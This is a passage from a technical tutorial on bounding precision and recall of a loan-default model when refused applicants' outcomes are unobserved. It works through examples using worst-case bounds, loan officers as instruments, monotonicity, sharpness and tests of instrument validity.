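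To put this more exactly, the average is at least λ whenever E[(b(X) − λ) × r(X)] is at least zero. For any given λ, this expression is largest if r(x) equals U(x) where b(x) is above λ, and L(x) where b(x) is below λ. (Where b(x) equals λ, the choice makes no difference.) As λ rises, the largest attainable value falls, and the upper limit on performance is the λ at which it reaches zero:

E[(b(X) − λ) × L(X)] + E[max(b(X) − λ, 0) × P(D=0 | X)] = 0.

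For the lower limit, the highest rates go to cases with b(x) below the cut-off and the lowest rates to those above it.

Suppose the model in the loan example gives only four different scores and flags applicants who score 0.5 or more. The counts below add up to the same totals as before.

| Score | Approved and defaulted | Approved and repaid | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 140 | 72 |
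| 0.2 | 20 | 180 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 300 | 40 |

If b(X) is the score itself, the measure is the generalized true positive rate, which is the average score of people who default. Among the 98 known defaulters it is 0.490. Counting the 70 refused applicants with a score of 0.8 as defaulters raises it to 0.619. Also counting the 72 with a score of 0.5 would lower it to 0.583, because 0.5 is below the new average. The upper limit is therefore 0.619.

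To find the lower limit, the analyst adds refused applicants in order of score, lowest first. Adding the 40 with a score of 0.1 lowers the average to 0.377, and adding the 50 with a score of 0.2 lowers it to 0.330. Adding the 72 with a score of 0.5 would raise it, so the lower limit is 0.330.

The cut-off can differ from the threshold for flagging. In this upper limit, the 72 refused applicants with a score of 0.5 count as people who would have repaid, even though the model flags them. For recall, b(X) is either 1 or 0 and the average lies between the two, so the cut-off always separates flagged cases from unflagged ones. This gives the same limits as before.

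Having a single cut-off greatly reduces the number of combinations to check. The example has 232 refused applicants, and there are about 7 × 10^69 ways to fill in their outcomes. Dervovic and Cashmore put the practical limit for trying every combination at around 15 missing labels. If the analyst sorts the refused applicants by b(x), there are only 233 possible positions for the cut-off.

A substitution that Charnes and Cooper published in 1962 also turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Let k be 1/E[r(X)] and let w(x) be k × r(x). The task is then to maximise E[b(X) × w(X)], subject to E[w(X)] = 1 and to w(x) lying between k × L(x) and k × U(x). The problem no longer contains a fraction, so standard software can solve it, including on a sample in which L(x) and U(x) are estimates. This takes more work than sorting, but it still works if the analyst adds a linear constraint that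 ties different kinds of case together, such as a ceiling on the overall default rate. With such a constraint, switching from one limit to the other may no longer give the right answer.

### Which pairs of precision and recall are possible

The separate ranges, 0.170 to 0.525 for precision and 0.362 to 0.875 for recall, might suggest that any precision in the first range can go with any recall in the second. It cannot, because both measures depend on the default rate among flagged applicants. Here are the four extreme ways to fill in the refused applicants' outcomes:

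| Hidden defaulters among the 142 flagged | Hidden defaulters among the 90 unflagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.694 |
| 0 | 90 | 0.170 | 0.362 |
| 142 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.875 |
| 142 | 90 | 0.525 | 0.636 |

Recall is at most 0.694 when precision is at its lower bound, and at least 0.636 when precision is at its upper bound. A precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.4 each fall within their separate ranges, but they can't occur together. With a precision of 0.5, 200 of the flagged applicants would default. At most 120 of the unflagged ones would, counting the 30 known defaulters and all 90 refused applicants, so recall would be at least 200/320, or 0.625.

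For the whole set of possible pairs, let q be the default rate among unflagged applicants. Precision is already the default rate among flagged ones, so

recall = P(F=1) × precision / (P(F=1) × precision + P(F=0) × q).

The records allow any q from 30/600 to 120/600, or 0.05 to 0.20, whatever the precision is. For a given precision, recall can therefore take any value from

precision / (precision + 0.3) to precision / (precision + 0.075).

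These pairs form a curved band that rises from left to right on a plot of precision and recall. The band covers about 56% of the rectangle formed by the two separate ranges. No set of outcomes could produce the pairs in the other 44%.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Both can be at their highest together, and both at their lowest together, so the separate limits give the correct range for F1, which is 0.231 to 0.656. But a lender worried about the combination of high precision and low recall needs the band, because the rectangle greatly exaggerates that danger.

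Knowing the overall positive rate would shrink the band to a line. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) writes precision, recall and F1 in terms of one unknown, the share of cases that are both flagged and positive. Selectively labelled data add a second unknown, the overall positive rate. Suppose the bank knew that exactly 20% of all applicants would default. There would be 200 defaulters in total, so 102 of the refused applicants must be among them. At most 90 of those can be unflagged, so at least 12 are flagged. Precision would then be between 0.20 and 0.425, and recall would be exactly twice precision, between 0.40 and 0.85. These bounds depend on the additional assumption that the 20% figure is correct.

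Without further assumptions, the data in this example cannot establish that flagged applicants are riskier than the others. Manski shows that one can bound the difference between two groups from below by subtracting the second group's upper limit from the first group's lower limit, and from above by subtracting the second group's lower limit from the first group's upper limit. The default rate is between 17% and 52.5% for flagged applicants and between 5% and 20% for unflagged ones, so the difference is between −3 and 47.5 percentage points. The model's recall could also be worse than random. Flagging 400 applicants at random would find 40% of the defaulters on average, and the lower limit on this model's recall is only 36.2%. For the flag to be worse than random, nearly all the unflagged applicants who were refused would have to be defaulters, and nearly none of the flagged ones. That is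 hard to believe, but ruling it out takes either an assumption or more data, such as a record of which officer handled each application.

The same need for consistency arises when analysts compare a model with all its possible alternatives. Liu and colleagues study whether a current model is on the frontier, meaning that no alternative could improve accuracy for two groups without treating them less equally. They measure accuracy by the rate of wrong classifications and fairness by how similar the two groups' rates of receiving each decision are. Missing outcomes make the performance of the current model and of every alternative uncertain. Liu and colleagues assign the same values to the missing outcomes when evaluating both models, because the worst case for one and the best case for the other might not be possible at the same time. The observed data show that some current models are not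 on the frontier, whatever the missing outcomes are. For each of these models, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under all possible values of the missing outcomes.

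## How an instrument narrows the bounds

Suppose the bank in the loan example assigned applications to its officers at random and recorded which officer handled each one. The officer is then an instrument, and whatever an analyst learns about the default rate from one officer's loans also holds for the other officers' applicants. The analyst can therefore narrow the ranges for precision and recall without knowing why an officer approved one applicant and refused another.

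Rambachan and colleagues also mention instruments other than people, including the shift or day of the week on which a patient arrives at a hospital and differences between US states in the timing of banking regulations. The derivation requires only that Y* and Z are independent given X. A real instrument may not meet that condition, but if it does, the remaining steps are mostly arithmetic.

### Several limits on one rate

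Independence means that applicants with covariates x have the same default rate whichever officer z they get:

P(Y*=1 | x) = P(Y*=1 | x, z) for every z.

Applied to one officer's cases, the worst-case bound is

P(Y=1, D=1 | x, z) ≤ P(Y*=1 | x) ≤ P(Y=1, D=1 | x, z) + P(D=0 | x, z).

Here P(D=0 | x, z) is the officer's withholding rate, which is the share of applicants the officer refused. The rate in the middle is the same for every officer, so it has to satisfy all the officers' limits at once. The analyst can therefore use the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper ones:

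- L(x) = the largest value of P(Y=1, D=1 | x, z) for any z
- U(x) = the smallest value of P(Y=1, D=1 | x, z) + P(D=0 | x, z) for any z

Manski published bounds of this kind in the 1990s. If an officer never handles a certain type of applicant, the analyst compares only the other officers for that type.

In the loan example, suppose officers A and B each received 500 of the 1,000 applications at random. Their decisions add up to the same totals as before, and we again treat the counts as shares of a whole population.

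| | Defaulted | Repaid | Refused | Lower limit on default rate | Upper limit on default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A, 200 flagged | 60 | 90 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Officer B, 200 flagged | 8 | 100 | 92 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Officer A, 300 unflagged | 18 | 252 | 30 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Officer B, 300 unflagged | 12 | 228 | 60 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Among flagged applicants, the default rate is at least 0.30 according to A's records and at most 0.50 according to B's. Among unflagged applicants, the rate is between 0.06 and 0.16, and both limits come from A's records.

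### The new ranges for precision and recall

The formulas for precision and recall stay the same, and the analyst simply inserts the new L(x) and U(x). Precision is the default rate among flagged applicants, so it lies between 0.30 and 0.50. Flagged applicants make up 40% of the total, so the limits for recall are:

- highest recall = (0.4 × 0.50) / (0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.06) = 0.847
- lowest recall = (0.4 × 0.30) / (0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.16) = 0.556

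| Records used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All loans, ignoring the officer | 0.170 to 0.525 | 0.362 to 0.875 |
| Officer A only | 0.300 to 0.550 | 0.556 to 0.859 |
| Officer B only | 0.040 to 0.500 | 0.100 to 0.893 |
| Both officers, compared | 0.300 to 0.500 | 0.556 to 0.847 |

Both ranges are a little over half as wide as when the analyst ignored the officer. To get the narrowest range for recall, the analyst has to combine the officers' limits on the default rates before calculating it. Calculating a range for recall from each officer's records and then taking the overlap would give 0.556 to 0.859. That range is correct but slightly too wide, because the highest possible recall combines B's upper limit for flagged applicants with A's lower limit for unflagged ones.

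The possible pairs of precision and recall still form a band. For a given precision, recall can now range from precision / (precision + 0.24) to precision / (precision + 0.09). If precision is 0.30, for example, recall is at most 0.769.

For other measures of positive-class performance, the only change is that U(X) − L(X), which is now the gap between the limits, replaces P(D=0 | X) in the equation for the cut-off.

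The comparison also shows that flagged applicants are riskier than unflagged ones, by between 14 and 44 percentage points, and that the model's recall is better than the 40% that flagging applicants at random would achieve. The worst-case bounds did not establish either point.

Precision on the approved loans was 0.264, which the officers' records show is too low. Officer A recorded 60 defaults among 200 flagged applicants, so the default rate is at least 30% even if everyone A refused would have repaid. B's flagged applicants were comparable, so at least 60 of them would default too. Only 8 of those defaults were on loans B approved, so at least 52 of the 92 flagged applicants B refused would have defaulted. B was evidently good at identifying which flagged applicants would default, so it is wrong to apply the figure from approved loans to all applicants as if those refused were no riskier.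 Recall on the approved loans was 0.694, which is still within its range and could be correct.

Rambachan and colleagues express the same information as limits on the confounding function, their term for the positive rate among unselected cases minus the rate among selected cases with the same covariates. Of the 142 flagged applicants whom the two officers refused, between 52 and 132 would have defaulted, or 37% to 93%. The rate among approved flagged applicants was 26%, so the difference is between 10 and 67 percentage points. An instrument is one of several ways to obtain such limits in their framework, and the formulas for precision and recall are the same for all of them.

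### How the withholding rate affects the width

The gap between each officer's limits equals that officer's withholding rate. The combined range can't be wider than the narrowest of these gaps, so its width can't exceed the most lenient officer's withholding rate. For flagged applicants, A's withholding rate was 25% and the combined range is 20 percentage points wide.

To see where the extra five points come from, note that an applicant who defaulted or was refused is simply one who did not get a loan and repay it. So the upper limit is one minus the largest share of known repayers in any officer's records, just as the lower limit is the largest share of known defaulters. The width is therefore

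U(x) − L(x) = 1 − (largest share of known defaulters) − (largest share of known repayers).

For flagged applicants, the gap between the upper and lower limits is 1 − 0.30 − 0.50, or 0.20. Officer B refused nearly half of the flagged applicants but still supplied the upper limit, because 100 of B's 200 flagged applicants repaid a loan, compared with 90 of A's. A strict officer who makes few loans can help narrow the bounds if those loans go to people whom a more lenient colleague would turn down.

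Adding officers can narrow the range further, but the outcomes of any applicants whom every officer would refuse remain unknown, so the range is at least as wide as their share of all applicants. If every officer always refuses a certain kind of applicant, an instrument does not narrow the range for that kind at all.

A low withholding rate narrows the bounds on precision more than the bounds on recall when positive cases are rare. Suppose a lenient officer refuses 10 of 200 flagged applicants and 15 of 300 unflagged ones, and records 7 defaults among the flagged and 3 among the others. Precision is then between 0.035 and 0.085, a range of five percentage points. But recall could be from 7/25 to 17/20, or 0.28 to 0.85.

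*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* also lets the analyst assume a limit on how likely a positive outcome is for any individual case. If no applicant had more than a 90% chance of defaulting, whatever the officer knew about them, then at most 90% of refused applicants would have defaulted. The upper limit for flagged applicants becomes 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.525, from A's records and 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.46, or 0.454, from B's. The highest possible precision therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.454. This assumption is stronger than it may seem, because it has to hold even for applicants about whom an officer knew something damning. The paper's own experiments allow any chance from 0 to 1.

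### Why the combined limits are sharp

For a yes-or-no outcome, no method can get tighter bounds than L(x) and U(x) from the two officers' records. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* proves this by constructing, for any rate between L(x) and U(x), a population that has that rate and fits every officer's records.

If the default rate among flagged applicants is 0.42, each officer's 200 flagged applicants include 84 would-be defaulters. A lent to 60 of them, so the other 24 must be among A's 50 refused applicants. B lent to 8, so the other 76 must be among B's 92 refused applicants. Both are possible. They are consistent with the records, and the default rate is the same for both officers, as the instrument requires. The same steps work for any rate from 0.30 to 0.50. A rate below 0.30 would imply fewer than the 60 defaults already recorded for A, and a rate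 above 0.50 would require more than 92 would-be defaulters among B's 92 refused applicants.

This construction is simple because one number, the default rate, describes the whole distribution of a yes-or-no outcome. If the bank distinguished between loans repaid on time, repaid late and not repaid, the limits on two of the rates could tighten the limits on the third, because the three rates must add up to one. For example, if at least half of all loans would be repaid on time and at least a fifth late, no more than 30% can default, even if the upper limit calculated for defaults alone is higher. With two outcomes, this adjustment is unnecessary because the lower limit for repayment is always one minus the upper limit for default.

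In the 1990s, Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl derived sharp bounds for the effect of a treatment when both the treatment and the instrument have two values. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (Levis, Bonvini and colleagues, 2023) gives the formulas, in which the lower limit is the largest of eight expressions and the upper limit is the smallest of eight. Selective labels involve only the outcome under D=1, so with two officers the lower limit is the larger of two expressions and the upper limit is the smaller of two. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* confirms that these simpler bounds match those from Balke and Pearl's method for selectively labelled data.

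Precision and recall combine the rates of many kinds of applicant, so we also need to check whether the limits for each group can all be reached at once. Jonzon, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Adding covariates to bounds*, call the limits pointwise sharp if, for each group, some population that fits the data reaches that group's limit, and uniformly sharp if a single such population reaches every group's limit. Jonzon and colleagues prove that averaging the groups' limits gives a sharp bound on the overall average only if the limits are uniformly sharp.

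Averaging the sharp lower bounds for separate groups does not always give a sharp lower bound on the average effect. For example, if a covariate is itself an instrument, the true effect is the same in every group. The data might allow an effect as low as −1 in one group and no lower than 0 in the other. Each limit is sharp for its own group, but a single effect cannot equal both, so their average is not a sharp bound.

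An analyst who treated the officer as an ordinary covariate would mistakenly average A's and B's limits instead of taking their overlap. For flagged applicants, the average lower limit is (0.30 + 0.04) / 2, or 0.17, and the average upper limit is (0.55 + 0.50) / 2, or 0.525, which are the same worst-case limits on precision as before. Taking the overlap uses the fact that the two officers' applicants have the same default rate, which averaging ignores.

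The instrument's definition doesn't link the default rates of different kinds of applicant, so their limits can be reached together. Recall is highest when the default rate is at its upper limit among flagged applicants and at its lower limit among unflagged ones, and both can happen at once. The ranges for precision and recall are therefore sharp too.

That changes if the analyst adds an assumption that connects them, such as the earlier one that exactly 20% of all applicants would default. A default rate of 0.50 among flagged applicants would account for the full 20%, but at least 6% of unflagged applicants also default, so the flagged rate can be at most 0.41. Precision is then between 0.30 and 0.41, and recall is between 0.60 and 0.82. The earlier ranges would still be correct but no longer sharp.

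### Comparing officers within groups of similar applicants

Sorting refused applicants by income or occupation did not narrow the worst-case bounds on precision. It can narrow them when an instrument is available, because officers may differ in the kinds of applicant they are willing to approve.

Suppose half of each officer's flagged applicants had missed payments and the other half had no credit history. Officer A tends to overlook missed payments, while Officer B tends to overlook a lack of credit history.

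| Flagged applicants | Defaulted | Repaid | Refused | Limits on default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, officer A | 54 | 40 | 6 | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| Missed payments, officer B | 1 | 30 | 69 | 0.01 to 0.70 |
| No credit history, officer A | 6 | 50 | 44 | 0.06 to 0.50 |
| No credit history, officer B | 7 | 70 | 23 | 0.07 to 0.30 |

The default rate is between 0.54 and 0.60 among those with missed payments and between 0.07 and 0.30 among those with no history. Precision is the average of the two rates, so it lies between 0.305 and 0.45. Without the extra covariate, the range for the same loans was 0.30 to 0.50. The range for recall also narrows slightly, to between 0.560 and 0.833.

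This happens because a comparison of overall averages has to take each limit from one officer for all flagged applicants, while a comparison within groups lets the analyst use whichever officer's records are more informative in each group. In general, the average of the groups' highest lower limits is at least as high as the highest of the officers' average lower limits, and the average of the groups' lowest upper limits is no higher than the lowest of the officers' average upper limits. Comparing within groups therefore can't widen the range, but it leaves a limit unchanged if the same officer supplies that limit in every group.

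Levis and colleagues prove the corresponding result for treatment effects when the instrument is independent of the added covariates. They illustrate how large the gain can be with a hypothetical trial in which two covariates completely determine how each participant responds to being assigned the treatment. Using the covariates narrows the bounds on the effect from a wide range that includes zero to a very narrow one that excludes it. Levis and colleagues call the example "somewhat extreme" and leave the size of the gain in other settings to future research.

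Comparing overall averages relies on the instrument being independent of the covariates. If officer A worked at a branch where most flagged applicants had missed payments, A's applicants would be riskier than B's overall, and the comparison would be wrong. Comparisons within groups would still be valid as long as the bank assigned applicants at random within each group. The analyst would then need the covariates to get a correct range.

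In practice, applicants can be sorted only so finely, because smaller groups contain fewer loans and give noisier bounds. Picking the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound from several noisy estimates tends to make the range look narrower than it is.

### What monotonicity does to the width

Monotonicity means that a more lenient officer would approve everyone a stricter one would approve. If it holds, the analyst needs only the most lenient officer's records. Because monotonicity covers defaulters and repayers alike, that officer has the largest share of known defaulters, which gives the highest lower limit, and the largest share of known repayers, which gives the lowest upper limit. The width of the range equals that officer's withholding rate.

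In the example, A is the more lenient officer and approves 75% of flagged applicants, while B approves 54%. If monotonicity held, A's range of 0.30 to 0.55 for precision would be the narrowest available. B's records lower the upper limit to 0.50, which could not happen under monotonicity.

To see why, sort flagged applicants by what each officer would decide: both would approve, only A would, only B would, or neither would. A's known repayers are those whom both would approve plus those whom only A would approve. B's are those whom both would approve plus those whom only B would. The first group cancels out when we subtract one from the other:

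A's known repayers − B's known repayers = repayers only A would approve − repayers only B would approve.

The left-hand side is 90 − 100 = −10 for every 200 flagged applicants. So at least 10 in every 200 would have repaid a loan that B would have granted and A would have refused, which monotonicity rules out. Among unflagged applicants, A has more known defaulters and more known repayers than B, so those records are compatible with monotonicity, and both limits come from A alone.

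The missed payments and missing credit histories show how this could happen. A was more lenient towards one group and B towards the other, so neither was more lenient towards everyone. Within each group, the records are compatible with monotonicity, and the more lenient officer alone determines both limits. The range is 6 percentage points wide for the group A favoured and 23 for the group B favoured, in each case equal to that officer's withholding rate for the group.

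Rambachan and colleagues consider monotonicity particularly unlikely when the instrument is the random assignment of decision makers. Decision makers differ in what they look for as well as in how strict they are. Differences in what they look for help narrow the bounds, because when officers disagree about whom to approve, their combined records include more outcomes than the most lenient officer's records alone. Assuming monotonicity does not narrow the bounds when the records are compatible with it.

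### An instrument that changes nothing, and a group in which everyone is approved

If every officer approved the same share of each kind of applicant, and the same share of those loans ended in default, all the officers' limits would be identical. The overlap would be no narrower than any one officer's range, so the analyst would be left with the worst-case bounds, which would still be correct. Levis and colleagues point out that studies using instruments usually assume the instrument affects the treatment, but bounds do not formally need this assumption.

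An instrument can still narrow the bounds when approval rates are equal. Suppose two officers each approve 150 of 200 flagged applicants, leaving 25% of outcomes unobserved. One records 60 defaults and 90 repayments, and the other records 40 defaults and 110 repayments. The first officer's records give a default rate between 0.30 and 0.55, and the second's give one between 0.20 and 0.45. Together they narrow the range to between 0.30 and 0.45, because the officers differ in which applicants they approve.

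At the other extreme, the bank could approve every applicant in a randomly chosen group. The analyst can treat this group as the caseload of one more officer, whose withholding rate is zero. The lower and upper limits then coincide, and precision and recall each have a single value. Suppose the group contains 80 flagged applicants, 32 of whom default, and 120 unflagged ones, 12 of whom default. Apart from sampling error, precision is 32/80, or 0.40, and recall is 32/44, or 0.727. The analyst can calculate both without the other officers' records.

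Without a group like this, the bounds on a default rate can meet only if one officer approves every would-be defaulter and one officer, possibly a different one, approves every would-be repayer. This could happen even if both officers refuse many people, but it is hard to imagine in a real bank.

Approving everyone is expensive when 40% of flagged applicants default, so a bank might do it for only some kinds of applicant. If it approved a random group of flagged applicants, it would learn that precision is 0.40, but recall could still be between 0.625 and 0.816 because the default rate among unflagged applicants would remain uncertain. If it approved a random group of unflagged applicants instead, it would learn that their default rate is 0.10. Precision could still be between 0.30 and 0.50, but recall would be between 0.667 and 0.769. In this example, the bank would learn more about recall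 by lending to the unflagged applicants its officers would have refused, and it would lose less money because only one in ten would default.

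## The assumptions an instrument must satisfy and how to check them

The lower limit of the 0.30 to 0.50 range for precision comes from officer A's records, and the upper limit comes from officer B's. An analyst can combine them only if both officers' flagged applicants would have defaulted at the same rate. This condition, the independence of Y* and Z given X, can fail if the officers received different applicants or offered different loans. Random assignment rules out only differences in the applicants.

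### Comparable cases

A court may send defendants with serious charges to its stricter judges. If the data include the charge, the analyst can put it in X and compare judges only on similar charges. If the data omit the charge, the strict judges' defendants may be riskier in ways the analyst cannot see, and one judge's limits will not apply to another's defendants. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, give two more reasons assignment may not be random: some judges specialise in certain kinds of case, and some sit only at certain times of the day or week. If some judges rotate through weekends and others through weekdays, the analyst should compare weekend judges only with each other.

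The same approach works at the US Patent Office, which sends each application to a group of specialists in that technology (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025, *Leniency Designs*). Assignment to an examiner within the group is then effectively random, so examiners are comparable within a group and period but not across the whole office. X must therefore include whatever the institution used to sort cases, even if the model under evaluation ignores it. If one judge handles all the serious cases, there is no other judge to compare with, so the bounds for those cases are the worst-case bounds.

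Chyn and colleagues warn against controlling for anything the examiner may have influenced, so X should exclude such data. Suppose loan officers rate each applicant as "stable" or "unstable", and a lenient officer gives the better rating more freely. That officer's "stable" applicants will then be riskier than a strict colleague's, even if the bank assigned applicants to officers at random.

Analysts can partly check comparability with a balance test, which compares the recorded characteristics of different officers' applicants. If the bank assigned applications at random within each branch and month, applicants' incomes should be about the same across officers in the same branch and month. The analyst should control only for branch and month in this test, because controlling for income would hide any difference in income. The analyst can add income back to X afterwards to narrow the bounds.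 A balance test cannot detect differences in unrecorded characteristics.

### One outcome, whoever decides

The instrument must also satisfy the exclusion restriction, which means that the decision maker affects the outcome only through the decision in question. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* treats this as automatic for selective labels, because the decision and the true outcome determine the recorded label. That is correct if each applicant has a single true outcome, but if a loan officer also sets the interest rate, the same applicant can have different outcomes at different rates.

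Suppose officer A lends at 12% interest and officer B at 6%, and some applicants would default on A's loan but repay B's. The bounds computed from each officer's records then apply only to default at that officer's rate, so intersecting the two sets of bounds is not valid. Assigning applicants at random does not solve this, because whether those applicants default would still depend on which officer they got.

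Courts have similar problems. Chyn and colleagues mention that judges who decide on detention may also decide whether a defendant gets a court-appointed lawyer, and that judges may differ in how often they warn or admonish defendants. A judge may also set the amount of bail, which could give a released defendant a financial reason to return to court. Pitman (2024), in *Quantifying Deterrence Effects in Judge Designs*, studies how much supervised release raises court appearance in New York City, where it became a de facto substitute for money bail after the state's bail reform. If supervision has any such effect, then whether some defendants would return to court if released depends on whether they are supervised.

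The requirement is somewhat easier to meet with selective labels. A study of how detention affects people needs the judge to influence the outcomes of detained and released defendants only through the detention decision. Precision and recall involve only the outcome under release, so it does not matter if judges differ in how they treat the people they detain.

An analyst who knows the terms of each loan can also define Y* more narrowly. Officer A lent to 150 of 200 flagged applicants, of whom 60 defaulted and 90 repaid. Suppose 100 of these loans were at the standard rate, with 36 defaults, and 50 were at a higher rate, with 24 defaults. If Y* means default on a standard loan, the outcomes of the 50 applicants who paid the higher rate are unknown, as are those of the 50 whom A refused. A's limits on the default rate therefore widen from 0.30–0.55 to 0.18–0.68.

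The analyst can narrow the bounds by assuming that anyone who repaid at the higher rate would also have repaid at the standard one. That adds 26 repayers to the 64 on standard loans and brings the upper limit back to 0.55. The lower limit stays at 0.18, because some of the 24 who defaulted at the higher rate might have repaid at the standard rate.

### Variation in selection

An instrument narrows the bounds only if decision makers decide differently, and Chyn and colleagues point out that this requires some discretion. If every judge sees the same information and follows the same formula, their decisions may not differ.

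Where judges do have discretion, their decisions can differ widely. Chyn and colleagues cite a 1932 New Jersey study in which the most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants they were randomly assigned, and the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%.

A wide spread between decision makers helps studies of treatment effects, but the bounds depend more on how lenient the most lenient one is. With two judges who detain 60% and 90% of defendants, the bounds could still be 60 percentage points apart. They can be at most 10 points apart if the judges detain 10% and 15%, even though that spread is much smaller.

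### Why monotonicity is unnecessary, and why it is doubtful

Monotonicity, the assumption that a more lenient officer would approve everyone a stricter one would, is central to most research that uses judges as instruments because such research subtracts one judge's average outcome from another's. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, a strict judge would detain 30 whom a lenient judge would release, and the lenient judge would detain 10 whom the strict one would release. Detention raises the chance of conviction by 10 percentage points for each of the 30 and by 40 points for each of the 10. The strict judge's detentions then add three convictions and the lenient judge's add four. The strict judge detains 20 more people but has one fewer conviction, so the usual estimate is that detention lowers the chance of conviction by 5 points, even though detention raises that chance for all 40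 defendants.

Bounds avoid this problem because each officer's records limit the default rate separately, without subtracting one officer's average outcome from another's. The limits are correct regardless of why that officer approved people.

Monotonicity is a strong assumption about human decision makers. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain that it requires all examiners to rank cases in the same order and differ only in their thresholds. Patent examiners judge whether an invention is useful, new and non-obvious, and they may weigh these criteria differently. Examiners who agree on the criteria can still differ in skill. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of radiologists by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, in which differences in skill explained about 40% of the variation in leniency. Chyn and colleagues note that judges can also be harsh on average but lenient towards particular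 groups or offences.

Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, developed a test of the usual assumptions and applied it to pretrial detention in New York. Their data cover 256 judges, who each handled at least 50 cases and about 1,000 on average. The judges' detention rates ranged from 20% to 70%. The outcome was conviction, which courts record for both detained and released defendants.

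If judges rank defendants in the same order, two judges with the same detention rate would detain the same people, so their conviction rates should be equal if their caseloads are comparable. If one judge detains five percentage points more than another, their conviction rates can differ by at most five points, because detention can change the outcome only for defendants they would treat differently. On a graph of conviction rates against detention rates, the judges should lie on a continuous curve whose slope stays between −1 and 1.

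Frandsen and colleagues ran one version of the test by fitting a flexible curve and checking whether its slope was too steep or whether the judges' conviction rates departed from it by more than chance would explain. The test rejected the assumptions even with 15 knots (points where the curve's shape can change), but not with 20. More knots let the curve follow the judges' rates more closely, so this could mean either that the assumptions hold with a complicated curve or that the test had lost the power to detect a violation.

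Their main test makes fewer assumptions about the curve. They tried it on simulated data resembling the New York records, with 20 judges who each violated the assumption by influencing convictions in ways other than the detention decision. The test detected the violation almost every time only when the standard deviation of these influences exceeded about 10 percentage points. They judged 2.5 points to be a reasonable figure based on the real data. The test detected violations of about that size 70% to 80% of the time if they also assumed that detention could change the chance of conviction by at most 20 points.

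Bounds based on the New York judges could still be correct despite the rejection. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that tests like this one assess random assignment, exclusion and monotonicity together, and the bounds are still correct if only monotonicity fails. Exclusion could also fail for conviction but hold for the outcome a pretrial risk model predicts. For example, a judge's choice of lawyer might affect whether a defendant is convicted without affecting whether that defendant turns up in court.

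Courts where several judges rule on the same case provide more direct evidence, because the judges' disagreements are visible. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that Sigstad found frequent violations of monotonicity on such panels, but not severe enough to bias the usual estimates much. This is reassuring for studies of treatment effects but has little bearing on the bounds.

### A test of the instrument itself

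Analysts can test independence without assuming monotonicity. As the previous section showed, the gap between U(x) and L(x) is one minus the sum of the largest share of known defaulters and the largest share of known repayers. The gap cannot be negative if the default rate is the same for every officer, so

largest P(Y=1, D=1 | x, z) + largest P(Y=0, D=1 | x, z) ≤ 1,

where each term is the largest value for any officer z. A sum above one means that the lower limit L(x) exceeds the upper limit U(x), so no default rate fits all the records.

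In the loan example, the flagged applicants pass. Officer A recorded defaults among 30% of them and officer B recorded repayment among 50%, for a total of 0.80. The unflagged applicants also pass. Officer A recorded defaults among 6% of them and repayment among 84%, for a total of 0.90.

Now suppose officer C recorded 120 defaults among 200 flagged applicants and officer D recorded 100 repayments among another 200. The two shares add up to 0.60 + 0.50, or 1.10. At least 60% of C's applicants would default, and at most 50% of D's would, so the officers cannot have had the same kind of applicants on the same terms. Perhaps the bank gave C the riskier applicants, or perhaps C charged more interest. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and dropping one officer would remove the contradiction without showing that the other's limits hold for everyone.

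The test is stricter within groups of similar applicants. When we divided the flagged applicants into two groups, the sums were 0.54 + 0.40 = 0.94 for those with missed payments and 0.07 + 0.70 = 0.77 for those with no credit history. Both pass, but their average, 0.855, is closer to the limit of one than the 0.80 for all flagged applicants. A bad instrument can therefore pass on the pooled applicants and fail within a group. In small groups, a sum can also exceed one by chance.

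An invalid instrument can pass this test, although a valid one fails only because of sampling error. Suppose the bank had given officer A riskier applicants than B, so that 64 of A's 200 flagged applicants (32%) would default, including the 60 already recorded, but only 20 of B's 200 (10%), including the 8 already recorded. The officers refused enough people for both totals to be possible. The records would be unchanged, so the sum would still be 0.80 and the instrument would pass. But true precision would be 84/400, or 0.21, below the supposed lower limit of 0.30.

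Whenever the sum is one or less, no other test of the same records can show that the instrument is invalid, because the construction used to prove the limits sharp gives a population that fits all the records and has a valid instrument.

An instrument also cannot fail the test unless approval rates are high. The share of an officer's applicants who are known to have defaulted, or known to have repaid, cannot exceed the share that officer approved. So if no two officers' approval rates add up to more than 100%, the instrument passes no matter how badly the bank assigned applications to officers.

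### Offers that applicants decline

Rambachan and colleagues remark that when applicants can decline a loan, researchers may have a good model of the bank's offers but find it hard to reason about applicants' decisions to accept. An instrument makes this easier because the analyst does not need to know why applicants decline. D is 1 if the loan goes ahead and 0 if it does not.

Applicants who decline a loan still count towards the withholding rate. Suppose officer A refused only 20 of the 200 flagged applicants and offered loans to the other 180, of whom 30 declined. The 150 loans and their outcomes are the same as before, so A's range for the default rate is still 0.30 to 0.55.

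If the bank deletes declined offers from its files, the range appears to be 60/170 to 80/170, or 0.35 to 0.47. This is too narrow for all flagged applicants. It is also not the range for those who would accept a loan, because nobody knows how many of the 20 refused applicants would have accepted. The officers' remaining applicants may not be comparable either, since the share who decline can vary between officers.

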